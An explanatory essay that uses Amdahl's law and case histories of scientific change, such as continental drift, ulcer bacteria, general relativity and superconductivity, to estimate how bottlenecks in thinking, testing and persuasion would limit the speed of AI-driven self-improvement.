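# How long institutions and sciences take to change, and what that implies for the speed of AI self-improvement

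## The question, and the parts of a revision cycle

Companies and scientific fields rely on shared beliefs about how their part of the world works, and some of those beliefs are wrong. Replacing a wrong one often takes a company years and a science decades. A revision cycle is the whole process of noticing the error, proposing something better, testing it, winning agreement and putting the new idea to use. Historians of science and people who study business have long asked why this cycle takes so long. The question now matters for AI too, because developers use their existing systems to help build better ones, and the pace of AI progress depends on how long each round takes.

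There are two competing answers. One is that institutions change slowly because people think and talk slowly. People also sleep, train their successors from scratch and defend positions they took in their youth, so AI systems without those handicaps could get through decades of revision in months. The other is that most of the delay comes from the outside world. Cells divide at their own pace and a telescope points at one patch of sky at a time, so an AI that thought faster would still have to wait for results.

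The worry behind the dispute goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better still. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, think that weak forms of it, with people still involved, are arguably already under way.

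Good's argument does not specify how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate a process that feeds on its own output, and the example also shows how much the speed of growth depends on the length of each round. In the Chicago pile of December 1942, each neutron gave rise on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. About 0.6% of them were delayed because they came from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and without them the reaction would have died out. The pile's output therefore doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same factor on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky returned to the delayed neutrons as an analogy for a fast-thinking system that has to wait for new sensors and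 machinery, though he did not offer the pile as evidence about AI. Whether successive rounds of AI improvement would keep getting shorter without a growing supply of outside resources depends on further conditions, which economists have tried to model.

Few people in this debate hold either answer in its pure form. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, belongs to the fast-thinking side but grants that minds running a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both extremes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and asks what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. The candidates include the speed of the outside world, missing data,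 the complexity of some systems, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. In a short reply on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress, because he saw human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints as more binding than Amodei did.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) goes further towards the second answer. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that machines do nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and cheaper than people. The paper argues that four things would then hold science back: choosing which questions deserve resources, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and finding an institution willing to take responsibility for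 the decision. Mathematics and parts of computer science partly avoid these limits, because a computer can both produce the proposal and run the decisive check. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of a cycle each kind of delay takes up, and how far cleverness can shorten the delays that are hardest to reduce.

### Five parts, and what would shorten each

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn supplied much of the vocabulary for the early parts of a cycle. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called paradigms achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". He also used the word more broadly, to mean the set of shared theories, methods and model problems that a field takes for granted (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*). The broad sense is more useful for comparing sciences with firms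 and AI developers.

A cycle starts when somebody notices an anomaly, a result that violates what the paradigm leads people to expect. On Kuhn's account, scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can, and a crisis of confidence comes only after troublesome ones accumulate. If the anomaly is already in the data, faster minds would shorten this stage, and so would more minds, since a thousand readers can go through a thousand datasets at once. Neither helps if no instrument has yet recorded the anomaly. Some of the delay is also useful, because Kuhn thought that a field makes steady progress when its members commit to the paradigm and do not reopen it at every odd result. AI systems that dropped a theory at the first anomaly might work faster but do worse science.

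Proposing a new model is the part of the cycle that comes closest to pure thought. Amodei's example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could turn it into a general editing tool. One case picked with hindsight is weak evidence about the average delay, but it shows that a lack of insight can cause a long one. Genewein and colleagues discuss, but leave open, the hypothesis that AI faces an "abstraction barrier", meaning that systems trained mainly on human writing recombine human concepts and cannot form new ones from raw data. If the hypothesis is right, faster or more numerous copies would mostly produce more proposals within the old paradigm.

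The two sides disagree about testing. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that survives extreme conditions. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, simulations cut the list to forty, the programme picks six to make, and the instrument schedule has room for two. More thinkers would lengthen that queue, and faster ones would finish their work sooner and then wait. Better thinking might still select a more informative pair. It might also avoid the need for a test, though the writer Kevin Kelly denies that thought can do this. If the tests stay the same, only more equipment or a faster physical process shortens this part of the cycle.

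How often equipment limits the pace of research varies by field, and Yudkowsky suggested judging this roughly by how fully the equipment is used. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of apparatus time, so thinking twice as fast would do little to speed up their work. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that people limit the pace there more than instruments do. The inference is loose, because a closed laboratory may still have cells growing in an incubator.

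Winning agreement also takes time. According to Planck's principle, new theories win because their opponents die or retire, not because anyone persuades them. If so, this part of the cycle would depend on human lifespans. Yudkowsky called that a bottleneck of human stubbornness and ageing brains, which need not affect other kinds of mind. Ordinary procedure adds further delay. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers elsewhere reported spending about six hours on each review per round. Faster reading would save only a few hours of the 17 weeks. Fewer disputes and shorter queues would help far more, and adding minds could slow agreement if each has to be convinced. DeBardeleben insists that agreement among AI systems is not enough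 when a person or institution must take responsibility for acting on a result.

The last stage is putting the new model to use, which combines the kinds of delay found in the earlier stages. A firm has to plan the change, persuade its staff and customers, and then buy machines, rebuild a plant or wait for a regulator. Quick thinking shortens the planning and goodwill shortens the persuasion, but neither shortens the time concrete takes to set. An AI developer whose better model is software has much less to build, although it may still have to train the new system and check it before release.

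### Serial speed and parallel labour

Faster minds increase serial speed, which is how fast one mind or process gets through steps that must follow one another. Adding minds increases parallel labour, which is many workers, or many copies of an AI system, working at the same time. Parallel labour helps only where the work can be divided. Yudkowsky points out, for example, that nobody could have invented the jet aircraft and the internal combustion engine at the same moment.

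AI could in principle supply both. The systems in Amodei's essay run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI could add parallel labour quickly because copying a trained system takes much less time than educating a person. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A developer with enough computing power could start about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by pausing other jobs, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

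How much would the copies achieve? Yudkowsky thinks that human science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra people, though he admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team that chose its moves by vote. More than fifty thousand people took some part in the team, which played well above the level of its best individual members but still lost. Yudkowsky later conceded that the example was weaker than it looked, after learning that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game.

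The reason for the poor scaling matters more than its exact size. If discoveries mostly depend on earlier discoveries, copies of an AI system will have to wait for them as human researchers do. If the causes are committees, status and how little information speech can carry, most of the problem should not carry over to AI. Yudkowsky leans towards this second explanation. Amodei is hopeful for a different reason, which is that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, look independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

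### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering helps put the argument in numbers. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out that speeding up one part of a job cannot cut the total time below what the other parts take. He was discussing programs spread over several processors. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the rule with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding to the shop and back by horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, so the whole errand is only 2.5 times faster.

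In general, let p be the share of the original time that the faster part took up, and N the factor by which it speeds up. The slow share, 1 − p, stays as it was, and the fast share shrinks to p/N. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

However large N becomes, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of AI agents. There, N is the number of agents, and the serial share is the novel part of a task, which still needs a person's thought. Adding agents therefore doesn't speed up the novel part.

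Suppose a revision cycle takes ten years. Four years go to thinking (noticing the anomaly and proposing the new model), three to testing, and three to persuasion, which here includes both winning agreement and getting people to use the result.

| Change, each added to the one above | Thinking (years) | Testing (years) | Persuasion (years) | Total (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
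| None | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 | 3 | 3 | 6.04 | 1.7 times |
| Persuasion 100 times faster | 0.04 | 3 | 0.03 | 3.07 | 3.3 times |
| Testing time halved | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.57 | 6.4 times |

After the first change, even infinitely fast thought would save only another two weeks. After the second, testing takes up almost all the remaining time, which is what people mean by a testing bottleneck. Halving the testing time would have made the cycle only 1.2 times faster at the start, but it nearly doubles the speed once thinking and persuasion are quick. For the first side in the dispute to be right, thirty years of revision must fit into six months. By the formula, this 60-fold speedup is possible only if the parts that keep their old pace took up less than 2% of the original time.

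Hebenstreit and colleagues ran a similar calculation for a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project, with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which can't be shortened because of the biology involved. Doing the mental work 100 times faster shortens the project to 12.2 months. Also doing the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster shortens it to 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and the three fixed months then make up 83% of the project instead of 8%. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published reports about particular tasks. The team also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, and nearly all who answered thought such factors were too high for generating hypotheses and for designing and running experiments.

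Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed division between the part of a job that speeds up and the part that does not, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes. In research, that division may change. Better planning may reduce the number of tests, which shrinks the slow share, while many more easily generated hypotheses may lengthen the queue for the instruments. The formula also describes one job of constant size. A laboratory with a thousand AI researchers might not finish any single project much sooner but might run many more projects at once, a use of extra workers that computer scientists know as Gustafson's law.

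The shares in the ten-year cycle are made up, and the real ones have to come from histories of theories and firms, data on how new practices spread, and measurements of AI research itself. Even people who worked on a project find it hard to sort its time into the three columns. The eight researchers in the biomedical survey put 73% of their own projects' time under mental tasks, but that figure includes the publication process, which they ranked among the slowest tasks. Counting publication as persuasion instead of thinking reduces the estimated gain from faster thought alone.

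## Case histories: how long new scientific theories took to win acceptance

Historians have dated some changes of scientific theory closely enough to show roughly how long each stage took. Continental drift, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, general relativity and high-temperature superconductivity are useful to compare because the longest delay did not always come at the same stage. In each case, we can also ask what a much faster thinker could have concluded from the data available at the time.

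### Kuhn on why fields resist

Kuhn thought scientists are slow to accept a new theory partly out of stubbornness and partly because they judge it by standards they learned while working under the old one. In 1977 he listed five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can accept the whole list and still disagree about which theory meets it better. Bornmann and Marx (2011), in *The Anna Karenina principle*, find these criteria too abstract to tell us what a field needs before it will switch theories. Kuhn also believed that supporters of rival paradigms partly misunderstand each other because they use the same terms differently. Several natural scientists have criticised this claim.

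A dispute among botanists is a small example of how researchers defend a theory against contrary evidence. In some plant species, every individual is either male or hermaphrodite. Theory predicts that males should be rare in such species, because a hermaphrodite can reproduce through both its pollen and its seeds. Yet about half of the plants in the Mediterranean shrub *Phillyrea angustifolia* were male. Francq, Saumitou-Laprade and colleagues (2021), in *A paradigm shift, or a paradigm adjustment*, describe how some researchers kept the theory and doubted the observation, arguing that the hermaphrodites must really be females whose pollen did not work. Parentage tests published in 2002 showed that the pollen did work, but the doubts continued. In 2010 Saumitou-Laprade and others found that the hermaphrodites form two groups, each able to fertilise only the other, while males can fertilise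 both. This explained much of the advantage males needed to be so common, and a later discovery about how the plants inherit sex explained the rest. The puzzle had lasted about two decades. This account comes from the side that won the dispute, but it fits Kuhn's description well.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. The idea explained why distant continents had similar fossils and rocks, and why the climate in some places had once been quite different. Geologists had thought of mountains as wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth, but the historian Oreskes points out in *Continental Drift* that field mapping, gravity measurements and the discovery of heat from radioactivity had already undermined that theory. Many geologists nevertheless rejected drift in the 1920s, and the Americans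 were especially hostile.

Oreskes rejects the usual explanation, repeated by Bornmann and Marx, that geologists were slow to accept continental drift because Wegener had no plausible mechanism. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, which carry the continents along. Geologists read and cited his papers widely, and his mechanism is broadly the one they accept today.

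According to Oreskes, American geologists resisted continental drift because it conflicted with commitments they already held. They believed in weighing several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and then looked for support. Drift also contradicted a model of the crust that had predicted gravity measurements across the United States very precisely. It threatened the method of using present conditions to interpret the past, since a continent in the tropics might carry animals that had evolved elsewhere. In 1933 two geologists explained the matching fossils on separate continents by land bridges that had later sunk. The fossils were the only evidence for most of these bridges, but the idea caught on, and debate over drift subsided in North America for two decades.

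New measurements reopened the debate over continental drift. Rocks can preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from the time they formed, and in the 1950s two British groups used this record to show that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved. By the end of the decade, comparisons between India and Australia favoured moving continents. Meanwhile, the US Navy was funding surveys of the sea floor for military reasons. Between 1958 and 1961, Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published evidence of magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. Bornmann and Marx note that neither Mason and Raff nor their colleagues knew how to interpret the stripes.

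In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews published an explanation for the parallel magnetic stripes in the sea floor, and Lawrence Morley reached the same explanation independently. They proposed that new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards, and that its rock records reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. Survey data had confirmed this by 1966, and within two years geophysicists had built the evidence into the theory of plate tectonics.

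A faster thinker who had Holmes's papers in the early 1930s could reasonably have judged continental drift more plausible than sunken land bridges, but being confident would have been much harder. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the American science education group NCSE, places the crucial evidence on the sea floor and describes quick acceptance once it appeared. In a blog post responding to a talk by Oreskes, Milsom dismissed as fantasy the suggestion that the Navy's depth measurements from the mid-1930s could have led to plate tectonics.

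The clearest saving is therefore the two to five years between the publication of the stripes and their explanation. More speculatively, if geologists had taken drift seriously in the 1930s, they might have saved more time by pressing for magnetic surveys then, instead of waiting until a navy needed them for other purposes.

### Stomach ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample of stomach tissue. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there. Barry Marshall, then in specialist training, joined him in 1981. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, recounts that about thirty attempts to grow the organism failed, partly because the laboratory threw out its plates after 48 hours. Over Easter 1982 the laboratory was busy and left a plate in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared.

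By October Marshall had results from 100 patients. All 13 with ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach, carried the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. He concluded that it caused ulcers, which most specialists blamed on excess acid. The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its next meeting, but not his. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought the idea preposterous. Blaser later became a leading researcher on the bacterium, contrary to what Planck's principle would predict.

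Marshall's correlation could not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, because they might thrive in stomachs that were already diseased. Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer. A better test was to kill the bacteria and see whether ulcers came back. In 1985 and 1986 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues treated 100 ulcer patients with different combinations of drugs. Within 12 months, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still had the infection and in 21% of those who did not.

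The team published this result in 1988, but critics objected that bismuth, one of the drugs, might heal ulcers in some other way. Bismuth also darkens the stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. In 1993 an Austrian team reported a trial without bismuth. Ulcers recurred in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug, compared with 2% of those who also took antibiotics.

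In February 1994 a panel assembled by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for all ulcer patients infected with *Helicobacter pylori*. Its statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), still described it as difficult to establish that the bacterium caused ulcers, partly because most infected people never develop them. The panel's strongest evidence was that ulcers recurred less often after treatment.

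Marshall reached the right hypothesis within months of getting his data, so a faster thinker would have saved little time at that stage. It could have saved more by designing the decisive trial immediately and anticipating the objection about bismuth. Finding patients, treating them and following them for a year might still have taken two or three years, so the official advice could perhaps have come in 1986 or 1987 instead of 1994. That guess is generous, because doctors also had to find out by trial and error which drugs killed the bacterium.

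Researchers had reported stomach bacteria since the nineteenth century, but *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched the English-language literature of the decade before 1954 and found that they had already largely given up on the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, while treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. The usual explanation for why the discovery did not come decades sooner is that the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer ended this line of work in 1954, when he examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria. His staining method was unsuitable, and a paper he cited had warned about it, so a more careful reader might have caught the mistake.

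Researchers also lacked the tools. The physician Kimball Atwood notes on the blog Science-Based Medicine that flexible endoscopes, which let doctors take stomach samples easily and safely, became widely available only in the late 1970s. Nobody grew any species of *Helicobacter* until 1968, and that one came from mice. Once the tools existed, researchers made the discovery within a few years.

### General relativity

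Astronomers measured an anomaly in Mercury's orbit half a century before a theory explained it. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it was moving 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts that Simon Newcomb revised the figure to about 43 in 1882. Some astronomers looked for an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, while others tried altering the law of gravity. The search for Vulcan was reasonable, because Le Verrier had correctly predicted Neptune's position in 1846 from disturbances in another planet's orbit.

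Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's result. The explanation required no new instrument, so of the four cases this one best supports the view that faster minds would make a large difference. It is much less clear how many of the 56 years they would have saved. Einstein built on his 1905 special theory of relativity, which relied on experiments and theory about light and electricity that came after Le Verrier's result. Even a brilliant thinker in 1882 would have lacked some of that work.

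The new theory also predicted that the Sun bends starlight by an angle

δ = 4GM / (c²D)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light and D the distance from the Sun's centre at which the ray passes closest. For a ray that just grazes the Sun, this gives 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein's earlier calculation, made before he had the full theory, gave half as much.

To test Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, astronomers needed photographs of stars close to the Sun, which they could take only during a total eclipse. *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) describes the early setbacks. Rain ruined an attempt in Brazil in 1912, and war and rain stopped two expeditions to Russia in 1914. When an eclipse crossed the United States in 1918, the best instruments of California's Lick Observatory were still stuck in Russia. Einstein's prediction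 was still wrong in 1912 and 1914, so good weather in either year would have let astronomers discover the error.

During the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, the Sun was in front of an unusually bright group of stars. One British team photographed them from Brazil and another, led by Arthur Eddington, from the island of Principe off West Africa. The best instrument gave a deflection of starlight of 1.98 arcseconds, and Eddington's photographs, taken through cloud, gave about 1.6. A third instrument gave only 0.93, but the astronomers discounted this result because the instrument had performed badly.

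Some later writers accused Eddington of throwing out data that did not suit him. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, defends the decision. In 1979 astronomers published a new analysis of the surviving Brazilian plates using modern equipment, and the discounted set gave 1.55 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.34. In 1919 most astronomers wanted the result repeated at the 1922 eclipse before considering the question settled. Precise confirmation came only with radio telescopes, which do not need an eclipse.

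At the end of 1915, someone who saw how closely general relativity matched Mercury's orbit might have been fairly confident in the theory without eclipse observations, as Eddington was. Astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse to convince everyone else. Two British enthusiasts, Frederick Lindemann and his father, tried to avoid the wait by proposing to photograph stars in daylight, but the eclipse came first.

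### High-temperature superconductivity

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only when it is very cold. By 1983 the highest known temperature for superconductivity had been about 23 kelvin (−250 °C) for a decade. That autumn Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, began looking for better superconductors among metal oxides. They worked on nickel compounds without success before trying copper (Garisto, 2023, *April 1986*). In early 1986 they saw signs of superconductivity at up to 35 kelvin in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper.

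Two French chemists had studied the same family of compounds as Bednorz and Müller in 1984. Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* reported in April 1987 that the chemists had cooled their samples only to 77 kelvin and had prepared them in a way that, according to Bednorz and Müller, does not produce the superconducting form.

Few people noticed the Zurich result at first. Douglas Finnemore of Iowa State University told Time that his group read the paper, held a meeting and "decided there was nothing to it". Researchers had seen false alarms before, and Bednorz and Müller had not yet done an important magnetic test. A Tokyo group confirmed the result in late November. By the end of the year, three laboratories had reached about 40 kelvin by replacing barium with strontium. On 29 January 1987, researchers in Alabama made a compound containing yttrium that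 superconducted at 92 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can maintain.

The Alabama researchers and their partners in Houston kept the recipe secret until early March. By 18 March, when more than a thousand physicists crowded into a session in New York, several laboratories had made a series of related superconductors. The work needed only powders, a mortar, a furnace, and equipment for cooling and testing the samples.

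One episode suggests that better judgement could have saved about seven weeks at this stage. The American company Bellcore made samples of the yttrium compound on 3 January, but magnetic measurements suggested that this type of material was not superconducting. After news of similar work in China, its researchers measured the electrical resistance on 25 February and found superconductivity at 91 kelvin.

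A faster thinker might also have shortened the months-long gap between the first paper and the Tokyo confirmation. It is harder to see how one could have skipped the search, because Bednorz and Müller had no accepted theory to guide their choice of oxide, and physicists still disagreed about the explanation after they had the compounds. The case is an imperfect comparison with the other three because physicists quickly accepted an experimental fact, not a new theory. Their agreement did not lead to rapid use either. Garisto notes that the materials proved unsuitable for most of the commercial uses people had expected.

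### How reasonable was the resistance?

We can use the dates to roughly divide each delay. The "deciding test" here is the first result that gave most specialists a strong reason to change their minds, though some still wanted more evidence.

| Case | From first clue or search to proposal | From proposal to deciding test | From deciding test to wide acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | No clear starting date | 54 years (1912–1966) | About 2 to 5 years |
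| Stomach ulcers | 4 years (1979–1983) | 5 years (1983–1988) | 6 years (1988–1994) |
| General relativity | 56 years (1859–1915) | 3½ years (1915–1919) | 3 years or more |
| Superconductivity | Just over 2 years (1983–1986) | About 10 months | Less than 4 months |

The delays in the last column are fairly short, which suggests that scientists' refusal to accept good evidence was not the main cause of slow acceptance. Even the six years for ulcers include further trials that answered a real objection. Resistance may still account for part of the delays in the middle column, since people who dismiss an idea are unlikely to test it.

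Atwood argues that doctors had good reasons to doubt Marshall. Drugs that reduced or neutralised acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. Antibiotics have side effects, and before 1982 nobody knew which bacterium to target. The astronomers who wanted another eclipse and the physicists who remembered false alarms also had reasons for their doubts. Kuhn could accept much of this argument, because he thought commitment to a paradigm was useful.

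The defence is weaker when scientists refuse to run a test. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with an antibiotic mixture he had developed. In 1967 he asked the Greek government for a trial in which 50 patients would get his medicine and 50 the usual treatment. He wrote that he could understand why officials would not approve the medicine, but not why they would not test it. They turned him down. The surviving account comes from sympathetic biographers, and health officials cannot test every doctor's private remedy. Still, a trial of a hundred patients would have been worthwhile for a chance to learn the answer some twenty years earlier. More labour and cheaper trials would help most with ideas like his, which look unlikely but would matter a great deal if true.

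### Limits of case histories

All four challengers turned out to be right, which is why people still tell their stories. Bornmann and Marx quote a warning from marketing research that looking only at survivors makes it hard to learn what separates them from failures. Resistance also protects fields from bad ideas, and sometimes there has been too little of it. In the early twentieth century, some psychiatrists decided that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity, and they removed patients' teeth, tonsils and even internal organs. To weigh the harm done by scientific caution, a historian would also have to count the wrong theories it stopped, but most of those left little trace.

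The date of a theory's acceptance is often a matter of choice. Oreskes counts forty years from the first wide debate about continental drift to its acceptance. Pellegrini (2019) describes more than fifty years of resistance, and Frankel, in *The Continental Drift Controversy*, a sixty-year debate. According to *The shifting fortunes of drift*, a Times Higher Education review of Oreskes's book, some prominent American academics were still unconvinced late into the 1970s. Even a discovery as recent as high-temperature superconductivity has no single date. Rowell (1991), in *High‐Temperature Superconductivity*, says that the discovery of superconducting oxides could be dated to 1964, 1986 or 1987, depending on which oxide is meant.

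Popular versions of these histories can also be wrong about causes, as with Palmer's supposed role in the ulcer story. Kennefick shows how a careful scholarly question about Eddington's data lost its qualifications in popular books, until online reviewers were accusing Eddington of faking his results.

The hardest problem is that several causes of delay usually operate at once. In 1940 geologists had theoretical reasons to ignore continental drift, a world war was under way, and nobody had surveyed the magnetism of the sea floor. More open-minded geologists would still have lacked the surveys, and geologists who dismissed drift might have ignored the surveys even if they had existed. Amdahl's formula needs a share of the delay for each cause, but any way of dividing up years like these would be arbitrary.

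## Statistical studies of how scientific fields change

Statistical studies compare many scientists or fields, and can sometimes isolate a single cause of slow change. A case history follows only one sequence of events, so it cannot show how long a field would have taken if its members had been more open-minded. For AI, the most useful cause to isolate is people's attachment to old ideas. If the delay comes mainly from people who will not change their minds, AI systems might avoid much of it, because they need not have careers or reputations to protect.

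In his scientific autobiography, Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, argued that established scientists rarely change their minds, and that a field therefore has to wait until they are gone before it can change. This is now called Planck's principle. Older scientists could be slower on average to accept new ideas without holding up their field, as long as enough of them did accept the ideas or other scientists went ahead without them.

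### Do older scientists resist new theories?

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim about people using the reception of Darwin's theory. They followed the written opinions of 78 British scientists from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869. Those who rejected evolution were about ten years older on average than those who accepted it, so some writers have cited the study in Planck's favour. But age was only a minor factor in what any one scientist decided, which can happen when the ages of two groups overlap widely. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence on whether these scientists accepted evolution. Each opponent who came to accept evolution during those ten years is also a small counterexample to Planck's view that opponents seldom change their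 minds.

In geology, by contrast, older scientists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. The sociologist Peter Messeri expected something like this when a theory is still risky to support, because being wrong hurts senior scientists less. He expected younger scientists to accept the theory faster once it has a following and supporting it carries little risk.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) reviewed tests of this kind and found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept a new paradigm. They suggest that the disadvantages of ignoring a successful new paradigm soon become too great. Status may matter more in ordinary research, where no single result settles an argument. Like the case histories, these tests cover only theories that were eventually accepted, so they don't show how age affects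 the reception of good ideas that were never properly considered.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues used the deaths of leading scientists as a natural experiment to look for the effect of status in ordinary research. From a list of 12,935 leading life scientists, they picked the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half were 61 or younger, and about four in ten died suddenly. The team then used the software that suggests related articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. A typical subfield contained about 60 articles.

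They matched these subfields with 31,142 others around similar scientists who were still alive. They then compared how the yearly number of papers changed after each death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields. They excluded the dead scientist's own papers, so the results do not simply reflect the loss of one productive author.

After the star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The change was gradual, and by the fifth year the extra papers from outsiders fully made up for those missing from the collaborators. Averaged over the whole period, total output rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

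The additional work was unusually influential. Outsiders published about 38% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine, while the number of their papers in the least-cited quarter did not clearly change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but the growth came from papers that drew on literature outside it. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's competitors to take over, and were surprised that most of the new contributors came from other fields.

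This resembles what Planck described, although Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem not to have wanted to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered the field if the star's collaborators formed a close network or could limit access to money and journals. In a 2015 draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their leading position "a bit too long".

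The comparison with matched subfields makes this the best evidence that status itself slows change. However, the study measures papers and citations, not whether the newcomers were right or whether a mistaken belief was abandoned sooner. The researchers also warn against applying the result to fields such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the work. A handful of companies develop the most advanced AI systems, so in that respect AI development is closer to particle physics than to the small biomedical laboratories in the sample.

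### Career age and disruptive papers

Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, followed about 1.1 million researchers who had published for at least twenty years. The papers a scientist cited were eight years old on average early in a career and twelve years old after forty years. Fields with a larger share of older scientists also took up new topics more slowly. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, which suggests it might be a cause, but Cui and colleagues said they could not identify the mechanism.

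In May 2026 the same three researchers and Yiling Lin published a new version in *Science*, covering 12.5 million scientists. It attracted wide coverage for its finding about "disruptive" papers, meaning papers that replace established ideas with new ones. The team identified them with the disruption index, which uses only citations. For any given paper, it sorts later papers into three groups: n₁ cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ cite both the paper and some of its references, and n₃ cite only the references. The index is

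D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, its references, or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If two had cited only the new paper and six had cited both, D would be −0.4. The index runs from −1 to 1. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, explain the reasoning behind it, which is that a paper has apparently broken away from earlier work if later authors cite it without citing what it was built on.

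Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with career age in every field. Older scientists still combined ideas in new ways, but they built on existing theories more often than they overturned them. *Analüüs*, a report from the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR Novaator, adds that the papers scientists cited most over their careers had typically appeared about two years before the scientists' own first publication. It also describes a comparison of more than 190,000 research teams whose lead author had changed. The same team cited newer work when the lead author was younger. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated scientists, although a team that changes its lead author may also be changing its subject.

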